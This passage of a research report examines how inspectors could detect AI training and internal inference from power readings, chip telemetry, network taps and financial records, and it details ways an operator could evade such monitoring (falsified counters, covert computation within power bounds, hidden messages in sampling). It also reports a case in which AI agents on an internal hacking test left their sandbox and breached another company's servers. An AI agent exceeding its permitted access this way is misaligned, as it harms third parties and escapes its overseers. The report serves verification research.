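All these figures come from simulated power data, and the researchers haven't compared their model of inference with real readings. The alarm threshold depends on how inference uses power, so the false-alarm rate at a real site could be quite different. An inspector could instead set the threshold from the site's own readings, either from a period known to be free of training or from artificial comparison data generated from each set of readings.

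The detector also responds to any persistent cycle in its range, which could come from periodic bulk inference. The simulated sites spent 10 per cent of their power on small training and fine-tuning jobs, and the detector had to find a much larger run among them. If a rule allowed training up to a certain size, detecting a cycle wouldn't show that a run had exceeded the limit.

### Readings from individual machines and chips

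Researchers were identifying ordinary computing jobs from power readings before they applied the idea to AI rules. In *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues measured a server's power at the wall socket 200 times a second and matched the pattern to scientific programs they had recorded earlier. Their method scored 98 per cent for one version of the programs and 85 per cent for another, on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken identifications. The server ran one program at a time, on ordinary processors, and nobody was trying to hide its work. The researchers wanted to help operators schedule jobs around the electricity supply.

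Gargiulo and Kulp did something similar for an AI accelerator, the H200. They clamped a probe around its auxiliary power cables and made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second. The recordings cover 17 openly available language models, each doing inference and three kinds of training, plus 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier first separates AI work from other work, then training from inference. It was 97 per cent accurate on models that weren't in its training data.

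Training stands out at this level even when a chip has no others to wait for. After the forward and backward passes, the chip updates the weights, and it spends much of the update moving data to and from memory. It does less arithmetic during that time, so its power dips briefly in a way that inference doesn't reproduce. Every training recording included at least one complete update, but five seconds might not be long enough to catch one in a large run with long steps. All the recordings also come from a single chip, and the largest model has 21 billion parameters.

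A cheaper method uses sensors already in the chips. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine counters once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They collected about 117 chip-hours of data from nine types of NVIDIA GPU and identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy. When they left one type of GPU out of the classifier's training data and tested on it, accuracy on undisguised work was at least 99.4 per cent, so an inspector might not need new recordings for every new chip. However, the tests used at most eight GPUs at a time, and a frontier run uses many thousands.

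The source of the counter readings matters more than these small differences in accuracy. A developer that runs its own data centre controls the software that reports the counters and could make it return false values. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would need tamper-resistant counters, signed transmissions and protected monitoring software. When a developer rents machines from a cloud company, the cloud company can read the counters itself. An authority could ask the cloud company for the data, which the developer would have less opportunity to alter.

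Even a small error rate produces many false alarms at a large site. The counter method wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of non-training samples as training. At a 100 MW site with 91,000 accelerators, all doing inference, it would wrongly flag about 2,800 at any moment. An inspector would have to look for chips flagged repeatedly or for large groups flagged together. Across these studies, deliberate disguise can also lower detection rates, but it usually uses up some of the operator's computing capacity.

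### Comparing a chip with its permitted work

Both chip classifiers have to learn from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs only recordings of permitted work. The operator declares what a chip will do, an inspector records the current it draws while doing it, and software later raises an alarm whenever the current looks different from the recording.

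Kimpson tested a monitor on an H200 chip running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The permitted work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The monitor learned the usual pattern of each from five-second stretches of power recordings. It then checked readings from a separate day, in which Kimpson had hidden 192 training episodes among inference, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. Four episodes ran past the end of a recording, and the monitor caught the other 188, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

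Only about half an hour of that permitted work was text generation, and the rest was idle time. The check raised no false alarms during the text generation, but half an hour is too short to rule out a true rate of up to about six an hour. The recordings also have to come from several days. When Kimpson used about four minutes from a single day as the reference, the check flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days.

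An alarm from this system means that the chip is doing undeclared work, which may or may not be training. Non-AI programs set it off almost continuously, and so did permitted work that was missing from the reference. When Kimpson left out the recordings of prompt reading, the check flagged every sample of it. A developer that served dozens of models would need recordings of all of them, and new recordings after any change that altered the pattern. Nobody has yet tested how much work that would take, or whether the check can still distinguish permitted from undeclared work well when the list of permitted work is long.

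A monitor that raises no alarms may be broken. In one faulty set-up, the recordings used to set the alarm threshold included idle periods, but those used to train the software did not. This made the threshold too high, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes without any sign of a fault. Kimpson recommends regularly testing monitors with work they should flag.

### How much computation fits one power reading

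An inspector could also compare a chip's energy use with the work the operator declares. Any large excess would suggest hidden computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much computation could remain hidden and find that power readings alone limit it only weakly.

They describe a chip's power as

*P* = *r* × *F* + *P*₀

where *F* is the number of arithmetic operations per second, *r* is the energy that each one takes, and *P*₀ is power that the chip draws regardless. The meter gives only *P*. A chip doing a few expensive operations can draw exactly as much as one doing many cheap ones.

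Kimpson and colleagues found that an NVIDIA A100 used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a 25-fold range. Most of the difference came from the number format, since 32-bit arithmetic took about 13 times as much energy as 8-bit arithmetic. The values being multiplied also made nearly a twofold difference, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. An idle chip drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending partly on what it had just been doing.

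The researchers express the result as *β*, the most hidden computation that a power reading can't rule out, as a fraction of the chip's full capacity for the declared kind of work. Two limits apply, and *β* is the smaller of them:

- energy limit = *h* × (*r*_high − *r*_low) ÷ *c* + *b*
- capacity limit = *g* × (1 − *h*)

Here *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, *r*_high and *r*_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation might need, and *c* is the least that a hidden one might need. The term *b* allows for uncertainty about the chip's overhead power, and *g* is how many times faster the chip can do the hidden kind of operation. More declared work leaves more room for error in the energy total but less free time on the chip.

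For 16-bit declared work on an A100, *r*_high is 2.19 picojoules, *r*_low is 1.10, *c* is 0.51, *b* is about 0.26 and *g* is 2. The two limits both equal 1.16 when declared work takes up 42 per cent of capacity. In the worst case, a power reading therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the chip does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

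This bound is deliberately pessimistic, since it combines the values most favourable to someone hiding work, and perhaps no real job achieves all of them at once. In an experiment, however, the researchers hid work equal to 41 per cent of capacity without using more energy than honest work could have.

The bound falls to 0.34 if the inspector can rerun the declared work on separate hardware and knows the chip's clock speed. It falls to 0.071 if hidden operations also use at least as much energy as those in the language-model layers that the researchers measured, and to 0.059 if the inspector can also rule out the lowest idle power. The main obstacle is the clock speed, which nobody has a deployable way to verify independently. If the inspector doesn't know it, rerunning the work leaves the bound at about 1. These figures apply to one type of chip, and the researchers don't offer a version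 for a whole site.

### Why internal use raises no alarm

These studies test whether a chip is training or doing something undeclared. None of them tests for internal use, and their methods would not flag it at a site permitted to serve customers. Reading prompts and generating text are permitted there, and a request from the developer's staff involves the same two phases. This is true whether staff send 2 per cent of the requests or half of them, and a more accurate probe wouldn't change it.

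A probe might distinguish types of request. Agents reread long histories and write comparatively little, so a chip serving them may draw power in a different pattern from one serving a chatbot. But customers run agents too, and an inspector who recognised agent traffic still wouldn't know whose it was.

Unreleased models might be an exception, because a new model could look different enough to set off an alarm if the inspector had recorded only models on public sale. Kimpson used a single model for all the permitted work, so his results don't show whether the check can distinguish between models. Rahman and Tajdari cite a more intrusive system, WAVE, that identified families of inference work with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy, but its detailed counters added 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time.

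If the rule allowed only released models at a site, such an alarm could lead an inspector to discover internal use. Under a looser rule, the developer would add the new model to its declaration, the inspector would record it, and the alarms would stop.

Energy accounting could also help if the developer declared only its customers' requests and let an inspector rerun them, so that internal inference would count as undeclared computation. Even at the lowest bound, 0.059, the inspector couldn't rule out internal use of up to about 6 per cent of capacity, three times the 2 per cent estimated for the example fleet. The comparison is rough because it applies a result for one chip to hundreds of thousands. If internal use grew to 30 per cent of the fleet, the check might find it, provided the list of customer requests was accurate. Rerunning the requests wouldn't fully establish that, because it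 can confirm how much computation a request took but not who sent it.

### If all inference at a site were banned

Under a ban on all inference at a site, an inspector wouldn't need to know who sent a request, because any request would be a breach. If the site had no other work, the inspector could tell even from a monthly bill whether inference had stopped. A computing load of 100 MW uses about 73 GWh a month. Chips left on but idle, at a little under a quarter of their working power, would use about 17 GWh.

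Small amounts of continued use would be harder to find. Suppose the site had 10,000 A100s, which each draw 63 to 96 watts when idle and about 370 watts when busy. The site might draw 0.63 to 0.96 MW without doing any work. If the inspector accepted every reading in that range, about 1,100 chips could run inference while the others drew the minimum. The inspector could narrow the range by measuring the site's own idle power, especially since the 96-watt reading came just after heavy work and fell within seconds. An order to switch the chips off would be easier to check, because the operator would then have to explain any substantial load.

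The ban would be harder to enforce at a site that could still train models. If a training run used 90 MW and forbidden inference used 10 MW, a site meter would record the strong training cycle that the inspector expected. To find the inference, the inspector would need probes on individual chips or small groups of them. In principle, an inspector could use Kimpson's method in reverse, with training as the only permitted work, but Kimpson didn't test it that way.

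Reinforcement learning makes even this difficult, because most of its computing may go into generating rollouts, which is inference. A ban on inference that included rollouts would stop reinforcement learning at the site. If the ban exempted rollouts, some inference would again be allowed, and requests from the developer's staff could pass as rollouts on any of the chips that generate them.

The developer could also move its agents to another site where it still served customers, and the meters there would record nothing unusual.

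## What network traffic shows

Customers' requests reach a site from outside and the answers go back out, so network traffic could in principle show how much of the site's work is for people outside the company, which electricity use can't show. But text takes up very little network capacity, and much of the relevant traffic runs over links that outsiders can't measure.

### Three kinds of traffic

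The heaviest traffic is between chips inside a site, mostly gradients and intermediate results. It stays in the building, so only the operator can observe it unless an inspector puts equipment on the cables.

A developer's sites also exchange data, including copies of weights, training text and forwarded requests, over fibre that the developer owns or leases. A telecoms company that sells the developer a complete connection can measure how much data crosses it, but one that leases out bare fibre usually can't, because the developer attaches its own equipment at both ends.

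Traffic between a site and the internet is the easiest for outsiders to observe. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a Microsoft study of what encrypted traffic reveals, lists internet providers, government agencies and people on the same Wi-Fi network as possible observers. Encryption hides the text from them, but they can still record the size and timing of packets, the small units in which networks carry data.

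An internet provider may not know which data centre answered a request. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes data centres whose outside traffic passes through a backbone router, which also connects them to the company's own network hubs. A customer's request could enter the company's network at a hub in one city and continue over private fibre to a data centre in another. The provider would then measure the traffic only as far as the hub.

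Intelligence agencies could intercept more. Baker and colleagues include signals intelligence, the interception of communications, among the national activities that could help verify an agreement. But of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two listed cyber or signals intelligence as a way to find hidden computing capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten's own plan uses network measurements inside sites that inspectors already monitor.

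### How much capacity each activity needs

A token of English text takes up about 4 bytes, so a site that generates a million tokens per second sends out about 4 MB of text per second. Many home internet connections could carry that much traffic, which is about 32 megabits per second.

Chat services often send each token as soon as the model generates it, which adds a lot to this traffic. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token then takes up about 200 bytes, with the service's labels included. At that size, sending the same million tokens each second takes 1.6 gigabits (Gbit) per second.

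Agents add incoming traffic because their software may resend a task's whole history at every step. In the coding data used earlier, the model read about 500 tokens for each one it wrote. At that ratio, a service writing a million tokens per second would receive 500 million tokens of prompts per second, or 16 Gbit per second. If the service stored each history and received only the new part, the prompts would need less than 1 Gbit per second.

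Conventional training across several sites needs far more bandwidth. A model with a trillion weights has a trillion gradients, which take up 2 terabytes at 2 bytes each. Exchanging them between two sites every 10 seconds requires 1.6 terabits (Tbit) per second in each direction before compression, 50,000 times as much as the million tokens of plain text.

| Activity | Average data rate |
|---|---|
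| Writing a million tokens per second, text only | 0.032 Gbit/s |
| The same text, sent one token at a time with labels | 1.6 Gbit/s |
| Agents' prompts for the same output, with full histories | 16 Gbit/s |
| Training across sites, exchanging gradients every 10 seconds | 1,600 Gbit/s |
| The same training, exchanging once every 100 steps | 16 Gbit/s |
| The same again, with data compressed 100-fold | 0.16 Gbit/s |

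Only conventional training across sites stands out. It would fill sixteen 100 Gbit per second links, the link size that Cankaya and colleagues call typical at the edge of a data centre. This might not require an unusual cable, since modern optical equipment can send tens of terabits per second down one pair of fibres. An outsider would more likely learn of the capacity from whoever sold the equipment or the connection than by looking for new cables.

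The low-communication methods described earlier remove most of this difference. A run that exchanged data every 100 steps would need about as much capacity as a busy service for agents. A run inside one building needs even less external capacity, mainly to bring in training data and send out saved copies of the model. Sending 2 terabytes of weights to another site every hour would take about 4.4 Gbit per second.

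Internal inference never needs a conspicuous amount of network capacity. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents each sent a request as long as Steinberger's every 34 to 80 seconds, their prompts would total 1 or 2 Gbit per second across the company. If the agents' software ran in the same buildings as the model, almost nothing would cross the site's boundary except the researchers' instructions and the finished work.

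### A busy site with little customer traffic

An outsider who knew both a site's power use and its internet traffic could look for a mismatch. A site that runs at full load but exchanges very little data with customers is probably doing something other than serving them.

Outsiders would have difficulty knowing how much traffic to expect from a site that serves only customers. Cankaya and colleagues assume that an NVIDIA Hopper accelerator, such as the H100, can write 2,000 tokens per second. The 91,000 accelerators at a 100 MW site would then write 182 million tokens per second. Sending these tokens one at a time with labels would take about 290 Gbit per second, while sending them as plain text in bulk would take about 6 Gbit per second. Some models also write long reasoning that customers never receive. If nine-tenths of the output were hidden reasoning, the plain text would need only 0.6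 Gbit per second. The same site, at the same power, could therefore send anything from 0.6 to 290 Gbit per second while working only for customers, and slower serving would lower the whole range.

In an extreme case, such as a 100 MW site exchanging only 10 Mbit per second with the outside world, an observer who had measured every link could still be fairly sure that the site wasn't mainly serving customers. But training, research experiments, model tests, the generation of training text and internal agents can all run with very little outside traffic, so the mismatch between power and traffic wouldn't show which of them the site was doing.

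Adding a fast power meter would narrow the possibilities. If the meter showed no training cycle, and the operator wasn't smoothing its load, a large synchronous run would be unlikely. The site might then be running agents for the developer's staff, generating rollouts, or running many small experiments. An inspector could reasonably argue that the site's work was internal in the broad sense, without knowing whether any employee was using a model.

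A developer can prevent even this conclusion by mixing internal and customer work at every site. In the example fleet, internal agents use 2 MW of each site's 100 MW, so customer traffic would be about 2 per cent lower than if customers used the whole site. An observer who can't predict that traffic to within a factor of ten couldn't detect the difference, even if internal agents used 30 MW. A developer with a site that served no customers could also send meaningless encrypted data between it and the internet, since a few gigabits per second cost very little compared with 100 MW of computing.

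### What encrypted traffic gives away

Most research on encrypted model traffic treats the information it leaks as a threat to customers' privacy. The leak occurs when services send answers, because encryption adds only a small fixed amount of data to each message and the size of a packet still depends on the length of the text inside.

McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an observer could recognise the subject of a conversation from packet sizes and timing. They asked 28 commercial models about the legality of money laundering, in 100 wordings, and mixed in more than 11,000 unrelated questions. For 17 of the models, they estimated that an observer could pick out 5 to 20 per cent of the money-laundering conversations without false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on that subject. Some providers have since introduced countermeasures, but none of the three the researchers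 tested gave complete protection.

*NetEcho* (2025) describes how to use packet lengths and the intervals between packets to estimate how many tokens arrive at a time. Someone watching a customer's connection could therefore also estimate how much text the customer receives from a model.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, went further by trying to identify the model. They recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models and gave a classifier only the size, timing and direction of the packets. It identified the correct model 97.7 per cent of the time. It also sorted prompts into six categories, such as coding or mathematics, with 76.7 per cent accuracy. In 2,838 recordings of small teams of agents, it distinguished between ten kinds of task with up to 90.7 per cent accuracy, and it could still recognise tasks from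 a single agent's traffic.

This kind of classifier would not identify an unreleased model, because it can choose only among models it already has recordings of. Outsiders can't record a model that only the company can use, so the classifier would label its traffic as coming from one of the recorded models. The ten main models tested were also small, with roughly 3 to 14 billion weights, and ran on the researchers' own server. A frontier model on a busy commercial service could be harder to recognise.

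The observer's position is a bigger obstacle. Pouryousef and colleagues assume that the observer can separate one conversation from another. This is much easier near a customer's computer than on a data centre's main link, where thousands of conversations may share the same encrypted connections. But an observer near a customer's computer already knows that the user is a customer. To learn about internal use, the observer would have to watch the developer's offices or private network. Even there, an engineer might start a hundred agents in a data centre with a single instruction, and the observer would not see the agents' own requests to the model.

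### Taps that an inspector installs

An inspector with equipment at the site could record the traffic itself. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every link between a data centre's computers and the outside world, just inside the point where incoming messages are decrypted. The device would overwrite the parts of each packet that the operator could use to hide a message, and release packets on a fixed schedule so that the operator couldn't hide a message in their timing either. It would then calculate a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, and send only the hash to the inspector.

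The operator keeps the full data. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the corresponding prompts and answers to a secure facility, which reruns the prompts and checks that the results agree. The inspector learns whether the records are accurate without reading them.

The design doesn't require either side to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends, and the two sides jointly generate the random numbers that the device writes into packets. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 accelerators would produce at most about 1,260 petabytes of output per year, and that the hard drives to store it would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost. They haven't yet built the device, although similar components are already used in financial trading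 and military networks.

The taps are meant to stop an operator from getting the results of undeclared work out of a site. They wouldn't stop the work itself, and some results don't have to leave the site. If agents write training text for a model in the same building, the text can stay there. An operator could also hide results in customers' answers by manipulating the partly random choices a model makes among likely words. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a fully used site with 200,000 accelerators could send out about 40 Mbit per second this way, more than the 32 Mbit per second needed to send a million tokens of plain text every second. This is their worst case, and they expect that making inference exactly repeatable would reduce it.

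Cankaya and colleagues focus on traffic that serves outside customers and don't try to distinguish it from staff use. To do that, an inspector would also need:

- an account name in every record;
- independent evidence of who is behind each account, because the developer could give its staff ordinary customer accounts;
- taps between the model and the machines where agents run, because requests that stay inside the building would otherwise bypass the device;
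- a way to compare the customers' requests with all the computation at the site, which the power readings described earlier can do only roughly.

Baker and colleagues also consider taps on the traffic between chips. A secure cluster could compare this traffic with the operator's declared uses. The taps would record data from work that never leaves the site, so they could help an inspector find an undeclared training run. But researchers still have to work out how to confirm from such data that a cluster ran only the declared work. Even if they succeed, the inspector would still need the developer's records to connect each job to a user.

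### When internal agents broke into another company

Outsiders have noticed internal use without any of these instruments when agents acted on another company's systems. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported an intruder in its internal systems in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. Its logs contained more than 17,000 events from the attack, which had spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack. It didn't know which model the agents were using, but thought it could be a commercial model with bypassed safeguards or an open model that anyone could run. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still referred to "the attacker".

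The agents were OpenAI's and were taking an internal test of hacking ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company had no plans to release. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. Its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day it concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack. According to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a presentation by OpenAI, the company made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials found in its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because of the breach. OpenAI publicly admitted its role on 21 July, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

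Hugging Face had therefore detected the work of an unreleased model before the model's developer knew about the attack. But it had seen only what the agents did on its own servers. It couldn't tell how much inference had produced those actions, and the public learned from OpenAI whose agents they were.

An OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet in late May, before the breach, but this became public only with the company's report of 26 August, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later traced suspicious activity by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face back to 13 May, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents scoped out Hugging Face*, which relays a Reuters report. The traces had been on Hugging Face's servers for about two months before the breach, and outsiders recognised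 them only once they knew what to look for.

Agents that stay within their limits leave much less for outsiders to find. At the time, OpenAI ran its agents' actions in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that could get software from copies held inside the company. Some tasks allowed web browsing through a central system, but others had no internet access. A website might record an agent's visit, but the visit alone wouldn't show whether the agent was working for a researcher, taking a test or generating rollouts.

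Hugging Face noticed the agents because they broke into its systems. Had they stayed inside their sandboxes, they could have run for just as many hours without any other company noticing. A year without such incidents would therefore be no evidence that a developer had stopped or reduced its internal use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes plans for more isolated sandboxes and tighter limits on internet access. If these measures work, OpenAI's agents will leave even fewer traces on outside systems, however much the company uses them.

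## What purchases, contracts and accounts show

Agents that stay inside their sandboxes leave few traces on other companies' systems, but their developer still has to buy or rent the accelerators they run on. Outsiders can use records of these deals to estimate how much computing power the developer has. In principle, they could then subtract every other use and treat the rest as internal use.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
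|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Number and type of chips, and the buyer | Who uses the chips |
| Cloud contract | Who rents the capacity, for how much and how long | What kind of work it does |
| Power contract | The most electricity a site can draw | How much it does draw |
| Building and generator permits | Address, owner and backup power | What the occupant does there |
| Company accounts | Spending in broad categories | Spending on internal use |

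Most of these records are private, and the public sees only what companies and officials release.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the others to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

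Hiding 100 MW of inference at small sites, as in the earlier example, would take about 91,000 accelerators. That is less than a tenth of the chips unaccounted for, so sales records might not expose it. But a well-known developer would probably have to buy through intermediaries, because chip companies know their largest customers.

Knowing who owns computing capacity often doesn't reveal who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing from cloud companies. Google and Meta together own roughly a third of the world's AI computing capacity, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* notes that they divide it among their AI labs, cloud customers and other internal work. It isn't clear that the labs get even half of it.

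Epoch AI has since estimated how much capacity the largest developers use, whoever owns it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
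| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates their chips mostly from power and spending. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 GW of capacity for the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts into chips using the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, gave a similar result of 1.64 million H100-equivalents. But for the end of 2024, the two methods gave 384,000 and 506,000.

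The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The 1.4 GW figure for its power capacity comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors. By that figure, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but its reported cloud spending for the year was only about 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference.

Suppliers' documents sometimes reveal a contract that the buyer hasn't announced. According to *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, Anthropic's reported contract to rent computing from xAI for $1.25 billion a month became public through a SpaceX filing. Such a document can identify the customer and the price, but the supplier doesn't need to record whether the customer's own staff will use the machines.

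### What Anthropic's prospectus discloses

Anthropic published far more about its spending when it applied to sell shares to the public, submitting its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. OpenAI has filed only confidentially and has postponed its listing until next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

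Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses the filing to divide Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026:

| Use | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27 per cent |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.64 billion | 7 per cent |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | 66 per cent |
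| Total | $8.95 billion | 100 per cent |

The total and the cost of serving paying customers come from the filing, while the other two figures are Tom's Hardware's estimates. Serving customers clearly accounted for a minority of the spending, but internal use is grouped with training and research and could be almost any part of the $5.93 billion. Anthropic manages its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how much each workload uses. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that an amended filing compares the value of internal use at customer prices with the cost of employing staff, but that value doesn't measure the computing capacity used.

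The filing also describes Anthropic's largest contracts. Under one, SpaceXAI will supply Nvidia accelerators for about $3.1 billion a month once delivery is complete. Others cover Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and AMD's accelerators. Tom's Hardware lists the suppliers, hardware, amounts, dates and cancellation terms, but these details don't show what Anthropic will run on the machines.

Even the total was hard to work out from the contracts, and the first filing left it blank. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported up to $567 billion, while Tom's Hardware added up the named deals and got $782–807 billion. A week later, the amended filing put all purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The three figures may cover different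 sets of contracts.

Shares of spending also differ from shares of capacity, because Anthropic pays different prices for similar machines. Its computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. About half of that, $5.0 billion, was for short-term capacity, which costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts. If it cost 50 per cent more, that half of the spending would have bought only about 40 per cent of the capacity.

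### The residual estimate

An outsider who wanted to estimate internal use from these records could calculate

internal use = total capacity in use − customer serving − training, experiments and other work

This method counts as internal use whatever the outsider can't attribute to something else, so errors in the other figures carry over into the estimate. The estimate also includes any work the outsider forgot to count elsewhere, such as tests of new models.

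Outsiders can often estimate the computing used for a final training run, the one that produces a released model, from the model's size and the amount of training data. They have much less evidence about experiments and abandoned runs. Without a separate estimate for those, subtracting the known uses from a company's total computing leaves one combined figure for experiments, abandoned runs and internal use, and outsiders can't tell how much belongs to each.

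### Estimating customer serving from revenue

Revenue gives outsiders two ways to estimate how much computing a developer uses for customers. They can start with the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers:

serving cost = revenue × (1 − gross margin)

Dividing the result by the cost of running a megawatt of accelerators gives the power. Alternatively, they can estimate how many tokens customers bought:

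tokens = revenue ÷ average price per token

Dividing the tokens per second by the number that each accelerator can process gives the number of accelerators.

The margin can change too quickly for the first method to work without the company's accounts. Anthropic's margin rose from 12 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 85 per cent a year later. Applying the old margin to the $16.29 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 would give an estimated serving cost of $14.3 billion, well above Anthropic's entire computing bill. Epoch AI considered margins between 40 and 80 per cent in a calculation about 2025. That range would give $3.3–9.8 billion for the first half of 2026, and even the low end is more than a third above the $2.38 billion in the filing.

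If a company publishes its serving cost, outsiders don't have to guess the margin. They still have to convert the cost into power, which is uncertain because long-term and short-term capacity have different prices.

The token method depends on the average price customers pay, which may be well below the list price if large customers negotiate discounts. Prices and efficiency also change often. In September, Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 cost about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5, partly because of a lower price and partly because of more efficient computing. An outsider would have to know how much of the reduction came from each, since only the efficiency gain changes how many accelerators a task needs.

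Many customers pay by the token, but individuals can pay a fixed monthly subscription. A subscriber who runs coding agents all day brings in the same revenue as one who asks a question a week. Free users bring in no subscription revenue, but by Tom's Hardware's figures they could add as much as 27 per cent to the cost of serving paying customers.

Caching, the reuse of stored results, causes a larger problem. Only 5.2 per cent of tokens in the coding data cited earlier needed full processing, so an outsider who treated every token as fully processed would overestimate that part of the computing about 19-fold. Developers commonly charge less for reused tokens, so the outsider would also need to know what share of tokens were reused to convert revenue into tokens.

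Finally, other companies run some of the models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude on their own cloud services. Anthropic pays for that computing and counts all the revenue as its own. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20 per cent of the revenue from similar sales by Microsoft and didn't pay for the computing. Epoch AI says its estimates could change by around 10 to 25 per cent depending on whether it includes such capacity. For the example fleet, this would be 100 to 250 MW, at least five times the 20 MW estimated earlier for internal agents.

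### Published attempts to divide the computing

Epoch AI collected press reports on OpenAI's computing costs for 2024, which put training at $3 billion, inference at $1.8 billion and research at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over several years. Inference was a little under a third of the total. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing for inference and half for research and development, including training.

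Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* does a similar calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that have disclosed their finances. It estimates how many operations each model's final training run took, converts them into dollars, and compares the cost with spending on research and development. Because developers pay for this computing before they release a model, Epoch AI matches spending in one period with models released one quarter later. As with OpenAI, the final runs made up less than half of the spending.

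The rest of the research budget can include experiments, failed runs and generating training text, as well as agents that help researchers do all of these. None of the breakdowns has a separate figure for internal use. They may also put it in different categories, since Anthropic's accounts group it with research while a breakdown by type of computation would count it as inference. An outsider who combined an inference figure from one source with a research figure from another could count internal use twice or miss it.

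OpenAI's more recent accounts are public only because of a leak. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025 and paid close to half of that to Microsoft. Those payments show how much OpenAI depended on one supplier, but a payment to Microsoft could be for a training run or for running a researcher's agents.

### How large the error is

Suppose an outsider estimates that the example fleet has 1,000 MW in use, with a standard error of 100 MW, meaning that the true figure has about a two-in-three chance of lying within 100 MW of the estimate. The outsider puts customer serving at 500 ± 150 MW and training, experiments and everything else at 480 ± 120 MW. The residual is 20 MW. If the three errors are independent, their squares add, and the error in the residual is

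√(100² + 150² + 120²) ≈ 217 MW

The estimate is therefore 20 ± 217 MW, and the range within two standard errors runs from far below zero to about 450 MW. The outsider couldn't distinguish a developer with no internal use from one that devoted 40 per cent of the fleet to internal use.

These assumed errors are not especially pessimistic. Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI's power at the end of 2025 runs from 1,441 to 2,291 MW, a standard error of about 13 per cent, even though OpenAI had published its own figure. A wrong margin could cause a much larger error than the 30 per cent assumed for customer serving.

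To detect internal use with reasonable confidence, the residual should be at least twice its standard error. If the three inputs are equally precise, each can have an error of at most half the internal use divided by √3:

| Input | Assumed error | Error allowed to detect 20 MW | Error allowed to detect 200 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity in use | 100 MW | 5.8 MW | 58 MW |
| Customer serving | 150 MW | 5.8 MW | 58 MW |
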